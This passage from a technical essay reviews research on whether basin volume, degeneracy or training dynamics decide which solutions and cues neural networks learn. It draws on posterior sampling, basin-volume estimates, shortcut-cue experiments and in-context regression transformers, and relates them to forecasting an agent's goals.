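Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach with techniques from molecular dynamics, the simulation of moving atoms. According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang's team found that, in many classification and regression models, the volume of networks with low training loss was largest at a test performance similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. Yang's team calls this the high-entropy advantage, where entropy means the logarithm of volume. In one of their examples, the advantage disappeared once the networks were wide enough.

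This is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein had found. Pakman and colleagues noticed that Yang's group had used much larger training sets, and set out to measure what happens at sizes in between. They used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so volume is a count of networks. Their base model has 75,958 weights, so it has about 10^22,866 settings. They aimed to estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

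The Wang-Landau algorithm does this with a random walk through weight space. It tracks the walk on a grid with a cell for each pair of accuracies and steers away from cells it has already visited often.

1. Set the estimate g to 1 for every cell, and set a correction factor f to about 2.718, so that log f is 1.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (typically three to nine here) and compute the accuracies of the new network.
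3. Accept the change with probability g(old cell)/g(new cell), or with certainty if this ratio exceeds 1. The walk always enters a cell that it currently estimates to be smaller, and it enters one estimated to be ten times larger on one try in ten.
4. Multiply g for the cell where the walk now stands by f, and add one to that cell's visit count.
5. Once the visit counts are nearly equal (for example, when the lowest is at least 80% of the average), reset them, replace f with its square root and continue. Pakman and colleagues stopped when log f had fallen to 2^−17, which takes 17 such rounds.

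Without the correction, the walk would spend nearly all its time in the largest cells. It visits all cells equally only if g penalizes each one in proportion to its size, so the g that produces equal visits gives the cells' sizes, up to a constant. The next step is to find the test accuracy with the largest g among the cells where every training example is correct. The counts fall off so steeply on either side of this accuracy that a randomly drawn network that fits the training data would almost certainly score close to it.

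The method is slow because every step requires testing a network on all the training and test images. Pakman and colleagues split the grid into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk in each window and let neighboring walks exchange networks. They also confined the search to networks with at most five training errors and to a limited range of test accuracies. The base model with 600 MNIST images still took 304 hours, and a wider model took 645.

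The randomly sampled networks were compared with networks trained by gradient descent on the full dataset and by SGD on small batches, using a training method adapted to binary weights. Each table entry is the trained networks' lead over random sampling in test accuracy, in percentage points. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small images of clothing.

| Dataset and model | Method | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
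|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | Full-batch | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| | SGD | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | Full-batch | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| | SGD | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | Full-batch | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| | SGD | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | Full-batch | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| | SGD | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | Full-batch | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
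| | SGD | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | Full-batch | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| | SGD | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

In every row, the trained networks' lead was smaller at 600 examples than at 30. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training process matters most when data are scarce and that volume becomes dominant as data accumulate, which would explain why the earlier studies disagreed. But in four of the twelve rows, the lead grew between 300 and 600 examples. The largest increase, from 8.3 to 12.6 points for the deeper model on MNIST, may be noise, since the trained networks' accuracies varied by 4 to 6 points. The lead stayed above 5 points in every entry.

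An accuracy gap measured in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100%. On MNIST with the base model, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. With more examples, this ratio rose for all three models on MNIST but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. By that measure, the evidence that volume becomes the main factor with more data is mixed.

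In 16 of the 18 comparisons, SGD was closer to random sampling than full-batch gradient descent was. This would be expected if the noise from small batches makes training behave more like posterior sampling. But the noise could also have made training less reliable, and in many cases the SGD results varied more from run to run.

The studies also disagree about width. Peleg and Hein found that it made little difference to randomly sampled networks, but in Pakman's results the wider model beat the base model under random sampling in five of six cases, by about 1 to 2.5 points. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues described the volume hypothesis as an open question for wide and deep networks in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025).

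The binary weights are a more serious restriction for the question of goals. With weights of only +1 and −1, the network cannot move a small distance along a nearly flat direction, and the LLC has no direct equivalent. The experiment tests whether common solutions resemble trained ones, but not whether degeneracy makes those solutions common. Pakman and colleagues present the binary networks as a way to isolate geometric effects, not as a model of modern training.

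### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Another approach starts from a trained network and estimates how much of the surrounding weight space produces the same behavior. Huang, Emam and colleagues developed it in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020), and Scherlis and Belrose refined it in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. It works on networks with millions of continuous weights, which are too large for Guess and Check.

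Scherlis and Belrose pick a random direction in weight space and move away from the trained weights until the network's output probabilities differ from the original ones by a fixed amount, on average over a set of inputs. They record the distance and repeat this in other directions. If r is the distance and n the number of weights, the volume is proportional to the average of r^n.

The power n makes this average hard to estimate by random sampling. In a network with a million weights, a direction in which the boundary is 1% farther away contributes about 10^4,321 times as much to the average. Nearly all the volume can lie along directions in which the boundary is far away, but which no feasible number of random draws would hit, so the estimate is almost always far too low. Scherlis and Belrose therefore use the running averages of squared gradients kept by the Adam optimizer to sample flatter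 directions more often, and then correct for the uneven sampling. The chance that the result exceeds the true volume by a factor of 10^m is at most 10^−m, so when two versions of the method disagree, the larger estimate is the better one.

Some basins would have infinite volume if every point counted equally. For example, a weight attached to a pixel that is always blank can take any value without changing the output. Scherlis and Belrose avoid this by weighting each point by its probability under the initialization distribution, so the volume becomes the probability of drawing a network in that basin at random. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate this probability at one in 10^360,000,000.

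In their main comparison, Scherlis and Belrose used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Some had an extra loss term that rewarded them for doing badly on a separate set of images. These poisoned networks still reached a low loss on the ordinary training data, but they generalized worse and ended training with a smaller local volume. The volume was smaller even when measured on the clean training images, where the two kinds of network behaved alike. But the poisoned network started with a higher loss on all the data, and it had the larger volume until about step 30,000. Around that point, its losses on ordinary test images and on the separate set diverged strongly.

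This fits the volume hypothesis because it offers a reason why ordinary training doesn't produce such bad solutions. But the poisoned networks were trained on a different objective, so the comparison doesn't show that SGD avoided them because their volume was small. The estimate also covers only one neighborhood, the region reachable in straight lines from the trained weights, while a given behavior may occur in a vast number of separate regions. It also doesn't capture degeneracy as the LLC does. At small tolerances, the volume shrank with an exponent of about n/2, the value for an ordinary quadratic bowl. Scherlis and Belrose suspect this happened because they measured differences in output instead of training loss, or because they weighted the volume by the initialization distribution.

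They also split the question into two factors. For two regions of weight space, A and B, both with low training loss,

P(A)/P(B) = [V(A)/V(B)] × [D(A)/D(B)]

where P is the probability that training ends in a region, V is the region's volume under the initialization distribution, and D is the average factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability of points in it. If training sampled from the posterior, D would depend only on the loss, and volume would decide between regions with equal loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. They favor a weaker claim, that for suitably chosen regions the volume ratio matters more than the density ratio.

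The one-weight example above shows how the weaker claim can fail. The agent goes for the coin when w exceeds 1. About 16% of the initialization distribution lies in that region, so the volume ratio of the two behaviors is about 0.19. After a million steps of gradient descent, 76% of runs end in that region, a ratio of about 3.2. Training therefore multiplied the ratio by about 17, which reversed which behavior was more likely. Both behaviors lie in the same basin in this example, and the claim may do better when they lie in separate basins.

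### How the amount of data changes the volumes

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, used a similar estimator to study why networks trained on little data don't find the solutions that more data would lead to. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it is also a solution to the 60-image problem. Its test accuracy is 97.7%, compared with 67.5% for networks trained on 60 images. To estimate volume, Fan and colleagues measured how far they could perturb each network before its loss on the 60 images exceeded a threshold. The network trained on 60 images had the larger volume.

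Volume can therefore explain why training on 60 images gives a poor network, but the same result contradicts the idea that larger volume goes with better generalization. As the dataset grows, all the volumes shrink, but those of the poor solutions shrink faster. For a simple network on MNIST, the largest distance its parameters could move within the low-loss region scaled as the number of examples to the power −0.18, so ten times as much data shortened it by about a third.

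But a small volume does not by itself mean that a network will generalize well. Adding mislabeled images to the training set produced networks that generalized badly and had much smaller volumes than networks trained with the same number of added correctly labeled images.

The pattern held for four image datasets but not always for two other tasks, classifying points on a spiral and doing arithmetic modulo 97. On those tasks, when the training set was large enough, training sometimes found solutions with less volume than those found with even larger training sets. Fan and colleagues suggest that such small solutions may be so numerous that together they hold more volume than the large ones. They may be right, and the differences were comparable to the variation between seeds. But if only the combined volume of all similar solutions matters, the size of the region around one trained network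 is weak evidence for or against the hypothesis, which weakens the favorable results too.

### Why matching accuracy leaves goals open

Almost all of these studies score networks on held-out examples, which cannot distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one. If someone built Pakman's grid for the coin game, with test levels like the training levels, a network that had perfectly learned to move right would fall into the same cell as one that had perfectly learned to reach the coin. Mingard's comparison of whole sets of labels is finer, but it cannot distinguish these goals either.

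Sampled and trained networks can differ in ways that ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares modular arithmetic networks trained with AdamW to ones sampled from the high-entropy part of weight space. It reports that after both kinds had memorized some new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones dropped to about 75%. This difference in how the networks respond to further training may not carry over to their behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

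A gap in accuracy doesn't show whether sampled and trained networks have different goals either. SGD's lead over Guess and Check shows that the training process affects how well a network classifies new digits from a few examples. But both methods might tend to produce networks that use the same shortcut whenever the training data allow one, with SGD's networks applying it more reliably. Testing this requires running sampled and trained networks in probe situations. These sampling methods could help forecast an agent's goal only if the two kinds of network behave alike in those situations.

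## Volume-based predictions tested on changed inputs

Two kinds of experiment measure more than ordinary held-out accuracy. In one, researchers draw some networks from the posterior, train others in the usual way on the same images, and test both on altered images. In the other, they train a network on images where any of several cues, such as color or shape, is enough to predict the correct label. They then test it on images where the cues point to different labels to see which cue it uses.

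### A pixel that is always zero

MNIST digits have black borders, so some pixels are zero in every training image. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) uses these pixels to explain why posterior samples can fail on altered images. A neuron in the first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the weight on a pixel that is always zero has no effect on the network's predictions for the training images.

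The posterior reweights the prior by how well the network fits the training labels, and that fit doesn't depend on w. If the prior treats w as independent of the other weights, the posterior distribution of w is the same as its prior, no matter how many training images with black borders are added.

Under gradient descent, the gradient for w is also multiplied by the pixel's value, so it is zero on every example. Without weight decay, w therefore keeps its starting value. Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks all weights by a small fraction at each step. If the fraction is 0.0001, w has 0.7% of its starting value left after 50,000 steps.

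Suppose 100 such pixels light up at test time, each with a value of 3. The neuron's input then shifts by 3 times the sum of their weights. The table gives the typical size of that shift, using the prior's standard deviation of 0.1 from the MNIST experiments. The other settings are illustrative.

| Network | Standard deviation of each weight | Standard deviation of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior sample | 0.1 | 3 |
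| Trained with weight decay, starting weights of 0.1 | 0.0007 | 0.02 |
| Trained without weight decay, starting weights of 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Trained without weight decay, starting weights of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.3 |

The first and third rows match. When the prior is the initialization distribution and there is no weight decay, the posterior correctly predicts how often trained networks respond to the new pixels in a given way. It can't predict which networks will do so, but the starting weights can. With weight decay or a smaller initialization, the posterior gets even the frequencies wrong.

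Longer training with small batches wouldn't fix this, because the gradient for w is zero in every batch and so adds no noise. The LLC doesn't help either, since it doesn't depend on weights that have no effect on the loss.

The same argument applies when two pixels are always equal in training. Only the sum of their weights affects the training predictions, so the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. Izmailov and colleagues prove this for any fixed linear relation among the inputs of a fully connected network, and for fixed relations within small image patches in a convolutional one. An agent that received the positions of the coin and the end wall as two numbers would be in the same situation, because the distance between them would never vary in training.

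### Posterior samples on altered images

To sample from the posterior, Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but very expensive method that moves through weight space like a ball rolling over the loss surface. They averaged the predictions of 90 sampled networks. For comparison, they trained single networks by SGD with weight decay, and also averaged ten such networks. These are the accuracies for a fully connected network on MNIST:

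| Test images | One trained network | Average of posterior samples |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 69.5% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 63.3% |

A test on unaltered images would have found almost no difference. In another case, a larger network on CIFAR-10, the posterior average was over 5 points more accurate than the trained network on ordinary images, but on heavily pixelated ones it scored 44% and the trained network scored 69%. But when the researchers tested small CIFAR-10 networks on STL-10, a different collection of photographs, the posterior average beat the single trained network, though not the average of ten.

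Further measurements support the explanation based on unconstrained weights. Along directions where the training images barely varied, the sampled weights had almost exactly the prior distribution, while the trained weights were close to zero. Adding noise along those directions hurt the sampled networks but hardly affected the trained ones. Both kinds of network were about equally robust to noise along the directions where the images varied most.

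Izmailov and colleagues also trained networks without weight decay from starting weights of different sizes. Smaller starting weights gave better accuracy under most corruptions, consistent with the last two rows of the first table. Removing weight decay did little harm with ordinary initialization because the weights started close to zero.

The volume hypothesis is about a single draw from the posterior, and averaging many draws can hide how badly one of them does. Under one type of noise, averaging 10 sampled networks gave 85.3% accuracy and averaging 1,200 gave 91.3%. A single sampled network would probably have done worse than the average of 10. Under changed brightness, the number of networks averaged made little difference.

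Averaging also makes it harder to interpret the experiment most relevant to proxy goals. Izmailov and colleagues added ten pixels that perfectly indicated the digit to the training images, then tested networks on images without that signal. For convolutional networks, the posterior average scored 64.3%, a single trained network 48.6%, and the average of ten trained networks 73.0%. The single network's low score is therefore weak evidence that trained networks rely more on the shortcut, since the average of ten scored higher than the posterior average. For fully connected networks, the posterior average scored 90.8%, about 2 points above both the single trained network and the average of ten. So when averages are compared with averages, the posterior scored lower for convolutional networks and higher for fully connected ones.

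The same mechanism may explain part of the accuracy gap between sampled and trained networks on small datasets. With 50 training images, the posterior average scored 53.4% on ordinary MNIST digits and the trained network scored 66.4%. With 1,000 images, they scored 90.3% and 90.2%. A small training set leaves more input directions unconstrained, and test images can vary along those directions even when they come from the same source as the training images. Pakman and colleagues also found a gap that shrank with more data, although their networks used binary weights, which cannot decay toward zero.

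### Changing the prior

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that keeps first-layer weights small along directions where the training images hardly vary. They calculate the covariance matrix Σ of the training inputs, which records how much the inputs vary in each direction. They then give the weights a normal prior with covariance αΣ + εI, where α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. The weights have prior variance αs² + ε along a direction where the inputs have variance s², and prior variance ε along a direction where the inputs never vary.

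For a convolutional network on MNIST, this prior raised the accuracy of the posterior average under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. It did not help much with brightness or fog, which shift the average pixel value. The effect of such a shift depends on the sum of the weights in each filter, and a second prior that kept these sums small substantially improved accuracy on both. Priors with heavier tails than the normal distribution did not solve the problem.

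Lowering the posterior's temperature to 0.01, which sharpens both the fit to the data and the prior, helped with some kinds of noise but gave no significant improvement on average. For a weight that the data don't constrain, this temperature reduces the standard deviation by a factor of ten, much as weight decay or a smaller initialization would.

A defender of the degeneracy account could fairly blame the bad off-distribution behavior on the original prior rather than on posteriors in general. But this makes forecasting harder, because the forecaster cannot use the training labels to choose a prior in directions that the data do not constrain. The first new prior needs only the inputs, so a forecaster could choose it before training. The second was a response to particular corruptions on which the first had failed. Neither was meant to reproduce the distribution of SGD's solutions, as a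 volume-based forecast of trained networks requires.

### Which cue a network chooses

In the black-border case, the network's response to a new input is undetermined. Cue-choice experiments instead test what the network has learned to respond to. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained classifiers on images of simple shapes where color, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. For example, one class might contain only small red triangles at one orientation. After training, they tested the networks on every combination of these properties and measured how often the answers agreed with each cue. With three classes, a network that followed only color would score 100% on color and 33.3% on each of the other cues.

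Three architectures all preferred color, with scores near 100%. ResNet20, a convolutional network, also used size, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. When the researchers left color out, size became the preferred cue. On photographs of faces, the networks favored ethnicity over gender and gender over age, but the three cues did not fully account for their answers, so they must also have used something the researchers had not labeled. The order of preference was the same across ten random initializations of each network.

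Scimeca and colleagues attribute this order to the amount of parameter space that each kind of solution occupies. To obtain networks that followed an unpopular cue, they trained ResNet20 on all combinations of the properties, labeled according to that cue. These networks also fitted the original training set, where all the cues agreed. The researchers then compared solutions in several ways:

- They plotted the loss along two random directions from each solution. The low-loss region was wider and flatter around the color solution than around the orientation one.
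- They moved the weights away from a solution, retrained for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on the original training set and checked which cue the network then followed. Networks that started far from the color solution still returned to color, while those that started near the other solutions gradually switched to color as the distance increased.
- They joined color and orientation solutions by a curve along which the training loss stayed near zero. The networks along most of its length followed color and switched to orientation only near the end.

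These results fit the volume explanation, but they don't measure basin volume. The retraining test measures the region from which training leads to a cue, so its result depends on training dynamics, which a volume measurement is supposed to exclude. It also ranks shape above size, whereas ResNet20 preferred size to shape. The curve is a single path through a very high-dimensional space, so the fraction of its length where networks follow color need not match the fraction of the volume where they do.

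Scimeca and colleagues measured each cue's complexity by finding the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn it with less than 1% training error. Color needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This order matches the networks' order of preference among the cues. They connect this result to volume through a theoretical upper bound on the probability that random weights produce a function, which falls exponentially with the function's complexity. The bound limits how common a complex function can be, but it does not guarantee that a simple one is common. The complexity estimates also depend on whether training succeeded at each network size, so a cue that is hard to learn would look complex.

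### Learning speed as a rival explanation

Gradient starvation could also explain the preference for color. The network may learn color first, which leaves little gradient for learning the other cues. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* coined the term in 2018 and described the effect for features that differ in frequency. *Gradient Starvation* applies the idea to features that differ in strength, and its experiments include images where color and shape point to different answers.

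In one of these, the task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 with a quarter of the labels flipped. Color agreed with the label in 90% of one half of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. Spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty on the size of the network's outputs, gave 70.0% and 68.4%. A network trained on gray images scored 73.0% on the test data.

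The penalized network had still learned color. On blank images that showed only the reversed color, both networks scored 9.4%. But the ordinary network was completely confident in its color-based answers, while the penalized one was less confident, and the shape of the digit could change its answer. A similar penalty helped on photographs of celebrities, where hair color was correlated with gender. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

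This shows that a shortcut can keep a network from learning another usable feature, and that changing the loss can prevent this. It's weaker evidence that training dynamics rather than volume determined the outcome, because the penalty changes which weights have a low loss and so would change the posterior too. In the digit experiment, the two networks also differed greatly in training accuracy, so they were not equally good solutions to the original task. The researchers chose the penalty's settings with access to the test data, and they caution that the results are only a probe of how much control the method gives.

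In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties that *Gradient Starvation* combines into a feature's strength. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. To vary the two independently, the researchers generated inputs from two hidden features. They could make one feature more available by scaling it up, or make the other less available by passing it through layers of a random network. They then compared how much a trained network relied on each feature with how much the statistically optimal classifier would.

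Networks relied more on the more available feature when the two were equally predictive, and they did so even when it was less predictive if the difference in availability was large enough. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models had relatively little of it, but adding one hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function was enough to produce it. In image experiments, the features were the colors of a circle and a square, and networks relied more on the color of whichever shape took up more pixels. When a network classified birds, shrinking the background or removing its color made it rely less on the background.

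Hermann and colleagues support these findings with a theorem for an approximate model of very wide networks with one hidden layer. The theorem assumes that examples within each class vary little. It shows that the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's scale and μ measures its predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature's scale is more than about 1.24 times the other's.

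### When volume and speed favor the same cue

A cue's availability can affect volume as well as learning speed, as a small linear model shows. The model receives two cues, z₁ and z₂, each +1 or −1, which always agree in training and equal the correct output. The first cue appears at twice the scale of the second, so the model's output is 2w₁z₁ + w₂z₂. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the training data perfectly. On a probe input with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, the output is 2w₁ − w₂, and the model follows the first cue if this is positive.

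If both weights have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, models that follow the first cue make up 99.96% of the probability among the settings that fit the data. With a standard deviation of 1, they make up 63%. Gradient descent from starting weights with the same distribution gives the same percentages, because it moves straight to the nearest point on the line of solutions. The first cue's contribution to the output also grows four times as fast as the second's. A researcher who measured either volume or speed would therefore correctly predict the preferred cue, and might take this as support for the account based on that measurement.

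The predictions from volume and from training dynamics differ when one cue's learning rate is changed. If w₁ has one-sixteenth the learning rate of w₂, the first cue's contribution grows a quarter as fast as the second's. With starting weights of standard deviation 0.1, only 3% of trained models then follow the first cue. The posterior still puts 99.96% of its probability on models that do, because neither the loss nor the prior has changed. This result depends on training without weight decay, because a weight penalty in the loss would eventually pull the model to a single minimum, where it follows the first cue at either learning rate.

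A similar overlap occurs in the neural tangent kernel, a linear approximation of a very wide network around its starting weights. The kernel divides the functions the network can learn into components, each with an eigenvalue. The network learns components with larger eigenvalues faster. If the weights of the linear approximation have a normal prior with equal variances, those components are also larger in a typical random network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) identifies shortcuts with components that have large eigenvalues. Both accounts would predict that link, at least in the linear approximation.

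Neither Scimeca and colleagues nor Hermann and colleagues compare basin volume with learning speed for the same cues, so their results can't show which is responsible for the preference. Volume and speed may be less closely linked in real networks than in the linear model, because the features change during training.

### Biases visible before training

If a network's preference for a cue is already detectable at initialization, one could predict that preference without training the network. Hermann and Lampinen reported evidence for this in 2020. According to the summary by Hermann and colleagues, when two image features were equally predictive, networks usually preferred the one that a linear classifier could read more easily from the untrained network.

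*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) studies images of digits whose color matches the label 90% of the time. Color accounts for about 25% of the variance in the images, and the two directions of greatest variance mostly encode color. This remains true after the images pass through the neural tangent kernel's features. This suggests that the data and the architecture can favor a shortcut before any learning.

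Such forecasts may miss some shortcuts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* tests two shortcut labels on bird photographs, one that the network learned faster than the correct label and one that it initially learned more slowly. The paper's availability measure detected the first but could not detect a shortcut learned later than another shortcut. Availability also rose with the correlation between the shortcut and the correct label, so it depended on the training data as well as the network.

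Changing the architecture can also shift the preference. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) uses images that combine a handwritten digit with a photograph. Networks with ReLU, a standard activation function, relied mostly on the digit. Two learned activation functions shifted the preference toward different features, although accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on unambiguous images. The paper concludes that a bias toward simple features is not an inevitable effect of SGD. But a new activation function can change both how common a solution is and how quickly training finds it, so the result does not favor volume over dynamics.

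Direct measurements of volume have predicted outcomes less successfully. EleutherAI, a research group, applied Scherlis and Belrose's estimator to random networks with different depths, activation functions and weight sizes. Based on earlier work on the complexity of random networks, the group expected deeper networks and those with larger weights to have smaller local volumes, but they did not. The group also trained networks on modular addition. Networks with the ReLU and GELU activation functions had similar local volumes, but more of the GELU networks eventually generalized after memorizing the training data. The task had no competing cues, so volume might still predict which of two cues a network will follow.

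## Effects of stopping time on the strategy a network uses

Researchers can compare the two accounts by saving the weights at intervals during a single training run and measuring the LLC and the network's off-distribution behavior at each checkpoint. The checkpoints share a seed, an architecture and a source of data, so they differ mainly in how long the network has trained. If behavior on unfamiliar inputs changes while training performance stays good, the behavior a developer gets depends on when training stops. Researchers can then use the LLC to check whether the change coincides with a move to a more or less degenerate solution.

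### Transformers that generalize first and memorize later

The best-studied case involves transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer can work out a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained small transformers to do this for linear regression. Each input sequence has 16 pairs of x and y, where x is a list of eight numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The task is the set of eight coefficients in that sum, which stay fixed within a sequence. The network must predict each y from the pairs before it.

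The researchers drew M tasks at random and trained each network only on those. A network can do well with either of two strategies. The memorizing strategy averages the M training tasks, giving more weight to those that better fit the examples. The generalizing strategy is ridge regression, which estimates the coefficients from the examples alone, with a slight pull toward zero.

Suppose, for instance, x is a single number and the only training tasks are slopes of 1 and −1. The input contains one example, with x = 1 and y = 0.4. With the paper's noise variance of 0.125, the memorizing strategy gives slope 1 about 600 times the weight of slope −1, so it estimates a slope of 0.997. Ridge regression estimates 0.4/1.125, or about 0.36. If the true slope is 0.4, more examples will bring the ridge regression estimate closer to it, while the memorizing strategy's estimate will stay near 1.

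New tasks therefore reveal which strategy a network uses. Memorizing always gives a lower training loss than the other strategy, but the gap shrinks as M grows.

Carroll and colleagues trained networks with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768. Every step used 1,024 new sequences. The table shows when each network did best on new tasks and which strategy it approximated at the end of training.

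| Training tasks (M) | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Sequences seen by then | Strategy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 0.04 million | Memorizing |
| 16 | 2,570 | 2.6 million | Memorizing |
| 64 | 9,200 | 9.4 million | Memorizing |
| 128 | 14,700 | 15.1 million | Memorizing |
| 256 | 29,700 | 30.4 million | In between |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | 148.8 million | Ridge regression |

With 16 to 128 training tasks, the network's loss on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose to that of the memorizing strategy. The 128-task network would handle new tasks if training stopped at step 14,700, but not if it ran to the end. Networks trained on very few tasks went straight to memorizing, and those trained on 362 or more settled on ridge regression.

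The researchers also tracked the networks' outputs on a task that every training set included, and reduced these outputs to their two main directions of variation. At intermediate M, the outputs moved toward those of ridge regression before turning toward those of the memorizing strategy. The two directions captured only 27.5% of the variation, and random drift can produce similar turns in this kind of analysis. Carroll and colleagues trust the turn because the loss on new tasks changed direction at the same time.

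The new tasks in this experiment came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the test is mild. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left out a whole region of tasks by drawing the training coefficients from a cap on a sphere and testing on the rest of the sphere. Without noise, networks generalized to the whole sphere once the cap extended about 120 degrees from its center. The best possible predictor for the training tasks would fail outside the cap, because it assigns those tasks zero probability. Here too, then, the networks did not learn the strategy with the lowest achievable training loss.

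### Loss and degeneracy during the run

Carroll and colleagues explain the temporary use of ridge regression with the free energy formula, in which a lower λ matters more when examples are few and a lower loss matters more when they are many. Adding tasks should shrink the memorizing solution's advantage in loss and raise its λ. With few tasks, memorizing would have both the lower loss and the lower λ, so it would be favored from the start. With an intermediate number, the network would switch from ridge regression to memorizing partway through training. With many tasks, the switch would come too late to see.

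To test this, the researchers estimated the LLC of the fully trained networks. Among networks that ended up memorizing, the LLC rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression at around the value of M where the temporary generalization began. This supports the explanation, since the crossing might not have happened. But the estimates unexpectedly leveled off above 32 tasks. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may only partly implement the memorizing strategy. The sampling behind the estimates also had not fully converged for some of the networks trained on few tasks.

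The comparison concerns trends, not the time of the switch. With 16 tasks, the network began to shift toward memorizing after about 2.6 million sequences. For the free energies to be equal at that point, the difference in λ would have to be about 178,000 times the difference in loss per sequence. Carroll and colleagues do not test whether their estimates meet this kind of condition.

LLC estimates taken during the runs gave mixed results. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the LLC spiked around the step where the loss on new tasks was lowest, as expected if the network was moving to a more complex solution. For larger intermediate values, the spike was weaker or absent. In those runs, the loss on new tasks reached its lowest point near or during a decline in the LLC that affected all the networks. Earlier work on similar transformers had linked such a decline to many internal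 weights collapsing to zero. The curves for these runs do not show the expected rise, though the decline may have hidden it.

### Predicting the strategy from tasks and steps

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) turns the tradeoff into a numerical model and tests it on linear regression and two other problems. In one, the network is given the colors of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next color. It can either identify which training urn the balls came from or estimate the color proportions from the draws. In the other, it labels an item either from memory or by finding a matching item in the input.

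The model treats a network's output as a weighted average of the memorizing and generalizing predictions. After N training steps on D tasks, the logarithm of the odds in favor of memorizing is

η = γN^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK

where ΔL is the memorizing strategy's advantage in loss and ΔK is its extra complexity cost. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed the code and data needed to run each strategy and took the smallest file size. They then raised this size to a power β before taking the difference.

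The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the model to the outputs of trained networks. When α = 0, the evidence for the better-fitting strategy grows in proportion to the number of examples, as in ordinary Bayesian learning. A positive α makes the evidence grow more slowly, in line with the power laws that describe how loss falls during training.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the constants to some combinations of task number and training time, then tested the model on others. Across 72 sets of conditions, the model explained on average, for regression, 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs. For classification, the average agreement was 0.92, and for the urns, the average rank correlation was 0.97.

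The model also gives the time of the switch, which occurs when η = 0:

N* = (ΔK/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of complexity penalty to loss advantage would quadruple the time before the switch. Adding tasks raises the penalty and shrinks the advantage, so the model predicts that this time grows faster than the number of tasks. The urn experiments confirmed this, although the last two observed switches did not happen at the predicted times.

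These successes are stronger evidence than fitting an explanation to a known curve would be. But the complexity term measures the length of a program, not the volume or degeneracy of a basin. The model's posterior is also over two strategies that a single network blends, whereas the degeneracy account requires a posterior over complete settings of the weights. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the constants depend on the network's learning dynamics, so any effect of learning speed can enter through α and γ. The complexity penalty β also had to fall as the networks became wider, so one could not calculate it from the task alone. The fit covers only sequences from the training tasks and has not yet been extended to new tasks.

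### Explanations based on learning speed

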